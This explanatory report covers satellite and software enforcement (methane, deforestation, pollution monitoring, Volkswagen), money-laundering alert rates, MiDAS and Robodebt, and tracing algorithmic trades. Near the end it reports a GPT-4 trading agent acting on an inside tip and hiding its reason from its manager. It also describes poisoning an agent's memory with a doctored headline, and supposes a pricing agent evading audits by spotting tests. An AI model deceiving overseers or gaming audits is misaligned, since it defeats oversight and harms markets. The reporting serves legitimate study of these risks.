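The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so a large share of the methane released in supplying it escapes outside EU jurisdiction. The EU Methane Regulation, in force since August 2024, requires operators inside the EU to search for leaks and repair them. For leaks elsewhere, it provides for a rapid reaction mechanism and a monitoring tool based on satellite data. When the tool shows a very large release in an exporting country, the European Commission is supposed to ask that country's government what it is doing about the release.

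The regulation puts pressure on importers because the Commission can't order a company in Algeria or Texas to repair a valve. As adopted, it requires importers to show from January 2027 that fuel supplied under new or renewed contracts comes from producers that measure and report methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's. From August 2028, importers must report how much methane was released per unit of fuel, and limits on that figure are due to apply to new contracts from August 2030. Member states can fine companies that break the rules up to 20% of their annual turnover.

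This could affect producers that ignore UN notices, because losing a European customer may cost them more than a repair. But gas from hundreds of wells mixes in pipelines and liquefaction plants before it reaches a ship. An importer may not know which wells supplied its cargo, let alone whether one of them was under a plume. American officials and gas exporters raised this objection and pressed the EU for exemptions or a delay. In December 2025 the Commission kept the 2027 date but offered importers simpler ways to comply, including certificates from independent verifiers. Relying on these certificates makes enforcement depend on how strict the verifiers are.

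### Brazil's forest alerts

Counts of repaired leaks can't show what operators would have done without the alerts. Brazil provides better evidence because clouds sometimes blocked the satellites' view and prevented alerts. In 2004 the country's space research institute, INPE, launched DETER, a system that used frequent satellite images to find new clearings in the Amazon. It sent their locations to the environmental police, who had previously depended on tips and annual forest maps. Speed matters because inspectors who arrive during the clearing can identify the people doing it and seize their equipment.

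Inspectors go where clearing is worst, so fines and deforestation tend to rise together even if fines work. To avoid this problem, *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses clouds as a natural experiment. In a year when clouds hid more of a municipality, DETER produced fewer alerts there and the authorities issued fewer fines, for reasons unrelated to how much people wanted to clear. The study then tested whether deforestation was higher the following year. The deforestation figures came from separate annual maps, so the clouds that hid clearings from DETER did not also hide them from the study.

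They estimated that increasing enforcement by half reduced clearing by about 25%. For example, a municipality that went from 20 fines a year to 30 would lose about 30 square kilometres of forest instead of 40. They found no sign that the clearing had moved to neighbouring municipalities.

The method assumes that clouds affect deforestation only through enforcement. Cloudy years also tend to be wet, and wet forest is harder to burn, so the researchers adjusted for rainfall and temperature. The estimate still combines the effects of alerts and fines, so it isn't evidence that alerts would have the same effect if nobody acted on them.

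Brazil's later experience is consistent with this. After 2019 DETER kept issuing alerts, but the federal government weakened the environmental police and fines fell. INPE's annual maps show that clearing rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to 13,000 in 2021. It then fell to about 6,300 in 2024, after a new government restored enforcement. Land prices and politics changed over the same years, so these figures are weaker evidence than the cloud study.

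Evidence from other countries is mixed. Moffette, Alix-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics*, studied the effect of free alerts, and of subscriptions to them, in 22 countries. The probability of deforestation fell by 18% in Africa, but they found no clear effect on other continents. In Peru, Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) ran a randomised trial in which indigenous communities received alerts, along with training and pay for patrols. The programme cut forest loss by about half in the first year but only about a fifth in the second.

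People who clear forest can also adapt to the satellite's limits. DETER's early images could not reliably show clearings smaller than 25 hectares. *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen et al., 2018) found that large clearings became rarer after the mid-2000s while small ones became more common. Some landowners may have cleared in small patches to avoid detection, but the same pattern would appear if enforcement stopped the large operators and left smallholders alone.

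### Air pollution on days without monitoring

Polluters can also adapt to the timing of measurements. Under US air quality rules, many monitoring stations collected particles only once every six days, on dates that the EPA published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used daily satellite measurements to track pollution on the other five days. Because the monitoring cycle lasts six days rather than seven, it covers each day of the week equally often in the long run, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain a gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days.

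The satellites recorded about 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit, and Zou found no gap where stations measured every day. Cities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary improvement by asking residents and firms to cut emissions.

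A gap of 1.6% is small, but it can matter near a legal limit. Suppose the air a city's residents breathe follows the same pattern and averages 12.1 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, slightly above a limit of 12. A station that measures only on the cleaner days would record an average of about 11.9, and the city would pass.

Some local authorities appear to have gone further and stopped monitoring when they expected bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for stations that were more likely to stop recording on days with a pollution warning. A station in Jersey City collected 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 stations across the country, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Chance equipment failures should not cluster on days with a pollution warning.

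Automatic reporting can reduce this kind of manipulation. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared pollution readings in several hundred places just before and after China connected city monitors directly to the central government. Reported levels of coarse particles jumped by 35%, most likely because local officials had been under-reporting them.

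Like the six-day schedule, methane satellite passes are predictable, because the satellites' orbits are public. An operator who wanted to hide a planned release could vent the gas just after a satellite had passed, or at night. This is a hypothesis, which regulators could test with ground sensors that record around the clock.

### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion. Regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised the test from signals such as speed, engine running time and steering wheel position. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, without any employee having to act. More frequent tests of the same kind would not have helped, since every car would have passed.

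Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) connected portable gas analysers to the exhaust pipes of three diesel cars and drove them in cities, on motorways and in the mountains. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the work.

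On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, but both passed when tested on rollers. A third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on the road too, so it is unlikely that the equipment or the driving conditions caused the Volkswagens' results.

A faulty part could also have raised emissions, so the measurements did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled almost 500,000 cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained why. Their power to keep new cars off the market did much to make Volkswagen admit, in September 2015, that it had used software to cheat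 on emissions tests. The admission came more than a year after the road tests had raised suspicion. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

Britain's Department for Transport (2016) later tested 37 diesel models for its *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* and found that those built to the newest standard emitted on average about six times the laboratory limit on the road. It found no evidence that other manufacturers had used software like Volkswagen's. Much of the excess came from cars designed to do well in a narrow test. Some had emission controls that were automatically reduced in cool weather, which manufacturers said protected the engine. For most of these cars, improving the test was a more direct remedy than investigating cheating. The EU began to require road tests for new models in 2017, and roadside sensors in European cities have since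 measured much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules.

A pricing agent that recognises a regulator's simulated market could evade an audit in the same way. Auditors would then need to compare its behaviour in tests with records of its actual sales, as the West Virginia team compared cars' emissions in laboratory tests with their emissions on the road.

### What has to follow an alert

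If the operator didn't know about a leak and the lost gas is worth more than the repair, an alert alone may be enough to get it fixed. Deterring deliberate violations requires a credible penalty, which depends on follow-up as much as detection. If an operator saves $30,000 by illegally venting gas for three hours and a satellite has a 6% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $500,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings, assuming every detection leads to a fine. If only half do, the fine must exceed $1 million.

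| Chance that the satellite catches the release | Share of detections that lead to a fine | Overall chance of a fine | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12% | 0.72% | about $4.2 million |
| 12% | 12% | 1.44% | about $2.1 million |
| 6% | 90% | 5.4% | about $560,000 |

Doubling satellite coverage halves the fine needed to deter polluters, while following up on most detections cuts it by almost seven-eighths. More satellites are therefore a poor substitute for officials who can require an answer, inspect the site and impose a fine. The officials also need some measurements that the operator can't predict or switch off, and a later image to check that a reported repair worked.

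In an automated plant, the notice also has to reach someone who can change how the plant runs. A regulator can require each site to name a person with the authority to shut down the equipment or change its settings, and can hold the company liable if that person does not act in time.

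## How many alerts are false, and who bears the cost?

In money-laundering monitoring, most alerts are false. Even an accurate system would produce mostly false alerts, because unlawful payments are rare. Banks pay to review the alerts, but customers bear much of the remaining burden when a bank delays their payments or closes their accounts. The harm from a false alert depends largely on what happens before someone checks it. Authorities in Michigan and Australia treated automated alerts as findings and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

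### A million transactions

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 transactions, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are unlawful. Its system has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of the unlawful transactions and misses 100. The system also has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9,990 of the 999,000 lawful transactions. Of the 10,890 total alerts, 900 are correct, which gives the system a precision of about 8% and means that roughly eleven out of twelve alerts concern a lawful transaction.

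The first three rows below apply the same system to transactions with different base rates. The last two show what a looser and a stricter threshold might do.

| Unlawful share | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 5% | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |
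| 0.1% | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 38% |

When violations become ten times rarer, the number of true alerts falls by 90% while the number of false ones barely changes. A vendor's precision figure from one bank is therefore a poor guide to precision at another bank with different customers. For the same reason, only 13% of the images that the UN's methane model flagged contained a plume.

### Where to set the threshold

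Most systems give each case a score, and someone has to decide how high a score triggers an alert. Let p be the probability that a case is a violation, M the cost of missing a violation and A the cost of a false alert. An alert is worth raising if p × M > (1 − p) × A, which means that p must exceed

A / (A + M).

If a missed violation costs society $5,000 and a false alert costs $50 of an analyst's time, a case is worth flagging when the probability of a violation is above 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. A system with 8% precision can easily be worthwhile on these figures. But every flagged case must meet the threshold, and a system that averages 8% can still produce thousands of alerts with almost no chance of being right. The scores must also be accurate as probabilities, so that about one in 100 cases scored at 1% is a violation.

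The cost A depends on what the alert triggers. If it freezes an innocent customer's account and the customer loses $2,000, adding that loss to A raises the threshold to 2,050 / 7,050, or about 29%. A bank should therefore require much stronger evidence to freeze an account than to ask an analyst to look at it. A bank that ignores its customers' losses when setting the threshold will freeze too many accounts.

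*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of bank reporting to show that the threshold that deters best may not be the most accurate one. In the model, deterrence depends on the difference between a launderer's chance of being reported and an honest customer's, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. That difference is 93 percentage points for the loosest threshold in the table, 89 for the middle one and 60 for the strictest. The loosest would therefore deter most, even though 98% of its alerts would be false. However, the model assumes that the authorities who receive the reports judge them perfectly, which is unlikely when an office has 50,930 alerts to read.

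### How banks produce alerts and reports

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. The law requires banks to monitor their customers and report suspicions, so the banks' own software, or regtech, does most of the detecting. Authorities do not watch most payments themselves and see only what the banks pass on.

The simplest systems use fixed rules. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring. A rule can catch this by adding up an account's cash deposits over seven days. Four deposits of $3,000 would trigger it, but so would a busy café that deposits its takings every other day.

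Network models look at how money moves between accounts. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes a prototype that scores how closely an account resembles a "mule" account, one used to pass on criminals' money. It gives the highest possible score when at least three accounts send a customer money and the customer passes on between 85% and 105% of it within 48 hours. For example, a customer who receives $900 from each of five people and sends $4,400 to someone else the next day has passed on 98% of the money. A parent who collects money for a school trip and pays the coach company fits this pattern, as does a small online shop that pays its supplier as orders come in.

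The prototype combines this network score (weighted about 0.12) with a score from fixed thresholds (about 0.15) and one from a neural network that examines the account's last ten transactions (about 0.73). If the parent's account scored 1, 0.5 and 0.3 on these, the total would be about 0.42, and the system would require extra authentication and place a temporary hold. At 0.85 or above, it freezes the account and alerts a compliance officer, who considers whether to report the customer.

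On simulated data, the prototype reached an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.56 for rules alone. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. But its score for layering, in which launderers move money through many accounts to hide its origin, was only 0.13. Attacks made up 5.25% of the simulated transactions, far more than a bank would normally see. If the prototype's precision and recall were both 0.79, its false-positive rate would be about 1.2%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, about 6% of its alerts would be correct if attacks made up 0.1% of transactions.

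After an alert, an analyst checks the customer's history and closes the case if there is an innocent explanation. If suspicion remains, an American bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days. Investigators can search FinCEN's collection of these reports by name or account.

Few reports lead to visible action. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4% of reports drew a follow-up from law enforcement. If that share held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to a follow-up. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities in the EU further investigated about 10% of reports.

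These figures probably understate how useful the reports are. Investigators can read a report without contacting the bank, and a report that nobody needed in 2017 may help identify a suspect in 2022. The banks' lobby group also had an interest in showing that its members' work was wasted.

### Are over 90% of alerts really false?

Banks, software vendors and regulators often repeat that more than 90% of money-laundering alerts are false. *Project Hertha*, the BIS Innovation Hub's report on a joint experiment with the Bank of England, puts the rate as high as 95% at many banks. It cites a 2024 paper by Oztas and colleagues, whose subtitle describes it as a qualitative analysis of industry views. Such a study can record what practitioners believe but does not count alerts.

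The Bank Policy Institute's survey counted 16 million alerts and 640,000 reports. If each report came from a single alert, 96% of alerts led to no report. But some reports cover several alerts. If the average report drew on three, about 12% of alerts contributed to a report and 88% did not. These percentages measure what analysts decided, and analysts can wrongly dismiss an alert or wrongly report one.

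The claim therefore fairly describes how many alerts large American banks closed without a report in 2017. Most alerts probably concern lawful payments, given how rare laundering is, but nobody has measured the share. The figure is also not a false-positive rate. In the bank example, 92% of alerts were false, but the false-positive rate was 1%.

### Do heavy fines bury useful reports?

The law punishes banks for failing to report a launderer but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, argues that heavy fines therefore lead banks to report too much, and that the useful reports get lost among the rest. In the model, a bank files a report when

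c < p × I × F.

Here c is the cost of filing a report, p is the probability that the transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the authorities would uncover the laundering without a report, and F is the fine for missing it.

Suppose a transaction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being laundering, a bank that fails to report laundering has a 5% chance (I) of being fined, and a report costs $50. If the fine is $100,000, the expected penalty for not reporting is $5, so the bank does not report. A $10 million fine raises the expected penalty to $500, so the bank reports. Reporting is cheaper whenever the fine exceeds $1 million. If the bank ends up reporting everything, investigators cannot use the reports to decide where to look. As fines increase in the model, prosecutions first rise, then fall back to their original level.

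Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software drafts the report and cuts its cost to $5, a fine of just over $100,000 is enough to make the bank file. Takáts suggests lowering fines or charging a fee for each report. The authorities could return the fees to the industry as a whole, which would change banks' incentives without raising their total costs.

Takáts supports the theory with American data. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the theory, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. The decline in prosecutions also began before FinCEN issued its first fines for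 reporting failures, although other penalties had been rising since 1996.

Evidence from individual banks is more informative. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks later filed more reports, mainly when the inspection led to some action against them. High-quality reports increased along with low-quality ones, whereas banks merely protecting themselves would be expected to add only low-quality reports.

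dalla Pellegrina and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012, which suggest that bankers did over-report after a reform gave them more discretion. But they inferred the number of mistaken reports from their model. The inspection study has the stronger design because it followed the same banks before and after and used information on the reports' quality.

Even so, it does not refute Takáts, who predicts harm only when fines are excessive. The Italian authorities' actions ranged from letters of reprimand to requests for fines, and Gara and colleagues could not separate their effects. They also cite Unger and van Waarden's comparison of the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on persuasion, with the United States, where they relied on harsh sanctions. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, but in the United States they became more numerous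 without becoming more informative, though the two countries differ in many other ways. There is good evidence that ordinary supervision improves reporting, but only suggestive evidence that very large fines undo the improvement.

### What pooled payment data add

A bank sees only its own part of a laundering scheme. If money passes through accounts at six banks, each may see one unremarkable payment in and one out, while the operator of the payment system sees the whole chain. Project Hertha tested how much this wider view would help. It simulated 1.8 million British consumer accounts at eight banks, with 308 million transactions over a year, and added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. It trained models on seven types and kept the other three back as "new" patterns. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

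| Share of illicit accounts found | Known patterns | New patterns | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

With pooling, the models found five more of every hundred illicit accounts without raising more alerts. Pooling helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at different banks, and less with those that mixed bank transfers and cash. The models flagged about 1% of the simulated accounts, and about 1% were illicit, so the share of alerts that were correct roughly equalled the share of illicit accounts found. The share of alerts that were false would therefore have fallen from about 56% to 51%.

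These shares look much better than the 92% in the earlier example partly because Hertha counted accounts rather than transactions. Only 0.04% of its simulated transactions were illicit. At that rate, if a system caught 90% of illicit transactions and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones, about 3% of its alerts would be correct.

The threshold mattered more than the pooling. When the payment system's model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alerts were false, but it would have found only about a fifth of the illicit accounts. At a looser setting, it found 51% of them, and 73% of its alerts were false. Anomaly detection without examples of past crimes found only 6% of illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of its alerts were false.

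Experts designed Hertha's laundering schemes in advance, whereas real launderers would adapt to the system. The experiment left out business accounts, so it does not show how well pooling would work for an automated firm that pays thousands of suppliers. To keep the models accurate, banks would have to tell the payment operator what their investigations found, which raises privacy questions.

American banks are already allowed to share some data. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that FinCEN clarified in June 2026 what they can exchange in real time to stop scams. The Bank Policy Institute welcomed the clarification but wants Congress to write the protection into law.

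### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have tried to reduce reports that banks file only to protect themselves. Under guidance from October 2025, a bank need not report a transaction just because it is close to $10,000, but only if it has some reason to suspect a crime, such as an attempt to avoid the $10,000 rule, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025). The guidance also makes clear that banks need not document decisions not to report, although earlier FinCEN guidance had encouraged it, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. This could remove one cause of over-reporting, because banks may file a weak report when documenting a decision not to file would take just as long. But if banks stop documenting these decisions, it will be harder to check later whether they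 closed alerts correctly.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching changes in July.

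In Takáts's terms, the rule would reduce the expected fine for an isolated miss, so banks should file fewer weak reports. They might also spend less on monitoring. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports a debate over whether supervision will become smarter or just weaker. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October 2026. It would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final rule (K2 Integrity, 2026).

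FinCEN still imposes large fines for wilful failures to follow anti-money-laundering rules. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a securities broker for breaking these rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN had taken action against UBS Financial Services once before.

The EU is centralising supervision. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority began work in July 2025 and is due to supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms directly from 2028. Common rules for banks and other firms take effect in July 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how they will affect the number or quality of reports.

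### Who pays

Banks spend more than $200 billion a year on complying with financial-crime rules, according to the BIS Innovation Hub, though reviewing alerts is only part of this. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per alert, the 10,890 alerts in the earlier example take 3,630 hours, or about two full-time jobs. At the same rate, a bank with a billion transactions a year would need about 2,000 people. Customers pay for some of this through higher fees, and investigators have less time for strong reports because they also have to read weak ones.

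The harm to wrongly flagged customers is harder to measure, partly because the law forbids banks from telling them about a report. Takáts mentions that a bank falsely reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering. A less prominent customer might learn only that a payment is late or that the bank is closing the account.

Small firms are especially exposed. If a bank freezes a ten-person company's only account just before payday, the company can't pay its staff. A multinational would use another bank and call its relationship manager.

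Automated firms can expect more false alerts because they make more payments. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a firm that makes 500 lawful payments a year can expect five false alerts, and a firm whose software makes 50,000 can expect 500. A bank that closes accounts after a fixed number of alerts would therefore penalise firms for making many payments. Judging firms by the share of their payments that trigger alerts would be fairer, although a launderer could then hide a few unlawful payments among many lawful ones.

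### When authorities treat alerts as findings

The clearest evidence of the harm false alerts can cause comes from two benefit systems. Both cases involved individuals rather than firms, and many of these people had little money and no lawyer.

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the system could find that the person had committed fraud, without an official reviewing the case. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the benefits, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

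The state later reviewed the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 that a person helped make. The state stopped issuing fully automated findings and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

MiDAS would not have been unusually inaccurate as an alert system. About 15% of its automated findings were right, compared with 8% in the bank example. The harm came from attaching a penalty to each alert and treating a failure to respond as proof.

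Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated a person's earnings by spreading their annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each one. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 spent on benefits. The system would treat the income it had assigned to those 13 fortnights as undeclared and calculate a debt, which the person had to disprove with payslips that were sometimes years old.

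The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It repaid what it had collected, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Officials could have found the flaw in averaging by checking a few hundred cases against payslips before sending any letters. A stricter threshold would not have fixed Robodebt, since averaging could produce a large false debt as easily as a small one.

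A firm with an accountant and complete records could contest such claims more easily, but a sole trader who misses a notice would be in much the same position as the people in Michigan. The two cases are therefore a warning about automated penalties in general, but they do not show how often such penalties would be wrong for companies.

### Safeguards and their costs

Human review before any penalty is the most obvious protection, but it takes time, and the Michigan figures show that involving a person is not enough by itself. Reviewers need to see the underlying records as well as the score, and they need enough time to disagree with it. When there are more alerts than staff can review carefully, an authority can keep review meaningful by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more violations.

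Giving notice lets people correct simple mistakes, but it can also warn a launderer to move the money. Banks had been unsure what they could tell customers, according to NCUA's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications*. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the American banking regulators in September, is meant to clarify this. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may tell a customer that a delay or closure could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask what a payment was for, but must not reveal that a report exists. The café owner with four cash deposits could then clear up the matter with till receipts.

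Someone who did not make the original decision should decide the appeal, and quickly enough to help a firm that has wages to pay. If 5% of the 9,990 wrongly flagged transactions led to an appeal and each took three hours, appeals would take the bank about 1,500 hours and add about 40% to the cost of the first review. EU rules that apply from July 2027 let banks use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but they require meaningful human intervention and generally let the customer ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. These customer rights do not cover suspicious transaction reports.

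Publishing error rates would show whether these safeguards work. Precision is fairly easy to estimate. A second team could investigate a random sample of 400 alerts in depth, and if the true precision were 8%, the estimate would usually fall between 5% and 11%. Recall is much harder to estimate because missed violations are so rare. In the bank example, the system missed 100 violations among 989,110 unflagged transactions, so even a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about one. Planted test transactions would help, but they test only whether the system catches schemes the testers thought of. Publishing recall for each bank could also show launderers which bank to use, so a supervisor might publish only an industry-wide figure.

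## How can a violation be traced to an agent and the firm behind it?

An authority can usually trace an order to a broker and an account, because brokers and exchanges have to record both. It is harder to find out which program made the decision, which version was running and why the program acted as it did. AI agents add to the difficulty, since nobody writes down their decision rules and their behaviour can change without any action by the firm. The firm is often liable for its software even without this evidence, so the gap matters most for offences that require intent, and for agents that deal directly with strangers, where there is no broker or bank for the authority to ask.

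### From the event to the owner

To prove who is responsible, an investigator must connect an event to a piece of software, the software to an account, the account to a legal person, and the legal person to its owners. Suppose the account in the earlier spoofing example belongs to a small company that trades its own money and is not licensed as an investment firm. The company rents an AI agent from a software vendor. The agent runs on a language model hosted by another company and sends its orders through a broker in the EU.

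| Link | Evidence | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rebuilt order book | Bids for 6,000 shares vanished right after a sale of 500 |
| Software and version | Algorithm label, vendor's logs | The label is blank, and the host has since replaced the model |
| Account | Broker's client records | The broker names the company |
| Legal person | Company register | The company exists and can receive a fine |
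| Owner | Register of owners | A holding company abroad owns it, and the trail stops there |

The authority can trace the violation to the company, but not to the software it used or to its owner. It can still pursue the company, but it can't tell whether someone there told the agent to mislead other traders or the agent worked out the tactic itself. If the vendor has 40 other customers using the same agent, nobody knows to check their orders. If the company has no money, the authority can't collect anything without finding the owner.

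The links in the middle are the most reliable. Only four of the 34 jurisdictions that IOSCO reviewed had difficulty linking customers, owners or market participants to orders. Ownership records have become harder for outsiders to use. In 2022 the EU's highest court ended the general public's access to registers of company owners on privacy grounds, but authorities kept their access. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to FinCEN.

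### Labels for algorithms in order data

EU rules require investment firms to label the algorithms behind their trades, and Britain has kept the same text in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. If a program within the firm decides to buy or sell, the firm enters the program's label in field 57 of its transaction report. Field 59 identifies the person or program that executed the trade. For example, if a bank's model decides to buy 50,000 shares and a second program splits the order into 200 parts, the bank reports the model in field 57 and the second program in field 59.

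Under a companion rule called *Identification of the relevant parties*, trading venues record the same two fields for every order, including those that are never executed. Each label must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, whatever it trades, and a firm can't reuse an old label for a new program. An authority can therefore collect the records of what one program did across several markets. A 2025 EU regulation, reproduced by Springlex (2025), extended both fields to crypto-asset trading platforms.

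However, the labels cover only decisions that a firm makes for itself or for clients who let it choose their investments. The FCA's *Content and format of order records as referred to in Article 28* tells firms to leave the decision field blank when no person or algorithm inside the firm made the decision. The rented agent in the example works for the broker's client, so its orders look the same in this field as orders a customer types in.

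Firms also differ in what they count as one strategy. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), some firms treat trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands. Either practice can hide misconduct. If a spoofer spread 300 daily spoofing sequences across 300 strategy labels, each label would show the pattern only once a day. The briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined objective and produces observable behaviour, but this definition is not binding.

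The labels will probably survive the EU's effort to simplify reporting. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists optional fields that national authorities should stop prioritising, and neither algorithm field is among them. But ESMA intends to limit how far back firms must normally correct transaction reports to three years, down from five. A wrong label discovered in the fourth year would then stay wrong unless an authority asked for a correction.

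India's rules for retail investors close part of the gap the EU leaves. Under NSE's *Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), every order a client's program sends through a broker's programming interface counts as algorithmic and needs a tag. Investors who run their own program must connect from a fixed internet address. Commercial providers must run their algorithms on the broker's servers, and a provider that keeps an algorithm's logic secret must register as a research analyst and maintain a report on the algorithm. The exchange supplies the identifiers, and orders must stay traceable for at least five years, according to Kotak Neo's *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*. Business Standard reported that the full framework would apply to all brokers from 1 April 2026.

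The Indian tag would at least have shown that a program sent the orders in the example. It might not have shown which program, because clients who send up to ten orders a second get a standardised tag. An investor could replace a simple script with an AI agent at the same internet address, and the order data would look the same.

At the end of 2023, 19 of the 34 jurisdictions had no formal requirement to identify algorithmic orders, according to IOSCO. Ten of the 19 are simpler markets where the lack of a requirement may matter little, but the others include Hong Kong, Singapore and Brazil. The self-reported count may be slightly too high, because it includes Bulgaria, where the EU rule applies directly. About a third of jurisdictions routinely require firms to explain how their algorithms work. The rest ask case by case, and the firm may have changed the code by the time they ask.

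### What AI agents change

Rules for trading software assume that an investigator who knows the program and its version can work out what it did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents built on language models, explains why this often fails for such agents. With a conventional algorithm, the firm can show the written logic. The program's state consists of positions that the firm checks against its broker's records every day. A tested version behaves the same way until someone at the firm changes it.

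An investigator can examine an AI agent's model, instructions and explanations, but the agent has no written rule to read, and its explanations can be false. In an early experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure to perform and received an inside tip. It traded on the tip most of the time, and when it reported to its manager, it usually hid the reason for the trade.

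Agents also keep a memory, so a bad order can result from something an agent stored days earlier. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional agent that reads a doctored headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 on the fifth. An investigator who examined only the fifth day's news would find nothing wrong with it. In one simulation they cite, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss that the risk controls failed to prevent.

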